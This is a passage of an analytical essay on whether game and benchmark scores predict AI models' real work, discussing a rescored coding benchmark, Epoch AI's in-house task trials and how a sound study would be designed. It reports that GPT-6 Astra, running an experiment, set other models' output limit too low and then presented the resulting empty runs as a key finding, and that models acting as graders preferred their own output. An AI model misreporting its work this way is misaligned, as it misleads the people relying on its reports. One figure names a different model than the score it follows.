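In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June. Part of the gap may come from code that works but that nobody would merge. The tasks also differ in size and difficulty, and many SWE-bench fixes may be in the models' training data. Cognition could separate these causes by publishing how often solutions pass the functional tests alone.

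The headline score isn't the share of mergeable solutions either. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks for smaller faults, so

average score = share that clear the blockers × average mark of those that do

The average mark can't exceed 100%, so at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions must have cleared the blockers. If those solutions averaged 75%, about 61% of all its solutions would have cleared them. A maintainer happy to fix small faults would care more about this share.

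The maintainers wrote their acceptance criteria in advance, and software and language models apply much of them, but nobody merges the code. These criteria are stricter than the ones the projects had applied. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original. During one automated check, an agent found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted. After a person confirmed it, Cognition told the maintainers.

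The models' ranking changed fairly little between versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Most of the change was due to Cognition's own SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth. This drop is mildly reassuring, given that Cognition is grading its own product, and it shows again that a model's rank can depend heavily on the choice of coding tasks.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

FrontierCode covers one profession and one kind of product. Epoch AI instead took varied tasks from its own everyday work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article. Graders applied the standard they expect of employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to a model.

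None of the six models Hong tested in November reached that standard on any task, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. That index combines benchmark scores, so the result is evidence against using benchmarks in general, not only games, to predict useful work. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify which findings mattered.

An average of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October account of the same series, describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Even if most of the report was fine, it would have misled anyone who relied on it. Claude Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart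 despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Most games are also clearly defined, since the player either knows what counts as winning or can find out by trying. This is one reason to expect skill at games to predict performance on clearly defined work better than on open-ended work.

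The "none" result depends partly on which tasks stayed in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job. If a test drops tasks once models pass them, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for models. The result also depends on the standard for success. In November, two Claude models matched a contractor's work on analysing a data centre, though not an employee's, and an employer satisfied with contractors might call that success. The task set is also small and comes from one research organisation, so the result is weak evidence about other work, such as bookkeeping.

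### What would count as good evidence?

A convincing study would need more models. If game scores and work scores had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.95 with six models, the number in Epoch AI's study, and from about 0.3 to 0.8 with 30. The models should come from many developers, because versions of the same model are too similar to count as fully separate cases. Several should also be of similar overall strength, since buyers have trouble choosing between such models.

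It would then have to remove the effect of general strength. If *g* is the game score, *w* the work score and *s* a measure of overall strength, the correlation that remains between game and work is

*r*(*g*, *w* given *s*) = (*r*(*g*,*w*) − *r*(*g*,*s*) × *r*(*w*,*s*)) ÷ √((1 − *r*(*g*,*s*)²)(1 − *r*(*w*,*s*)²))

A correlation of 0.7 between game and work scores can be more or less informative, depending on how strongly each correlates with a model's overall strength. If both correlate with overall strength at 0.8, the partial correlation between game and work, controlling for strength, is (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17, so the game score adds almost no information about work. If both correlate with strength at only 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.6, and the game is well worth using as a test.

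The people running the study should choose the games, the harness and the scoring rule before they see any results, and then forecast how newly released models will perform. Otherwise they can pick a harness afterwards to support a particular answer, as the comparison of Fable and Astra shows. They would also want to know which models had trained on the games. And they should compare the game with a cheap alternative, such as a short coding test or Epoch AI's index, because evaluators could use one of those instead.

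Measuring the work would cost the most. The tasks should be a fair sample of some job, including the parts models can already do, and people who would use the results should grade them without knowing which model produced them. Using a language model as the grader is risky, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. With 30 models, 50 tasks and half an hour of grading per result, grading would take 750 hours and cost $75,000 to $150,000 at $100 to $200 an hour. Epoch AI is in a good position to begin, because it already runs Slay the Spire, EBR-bench and its own work tasks, and could run the same models on all three.
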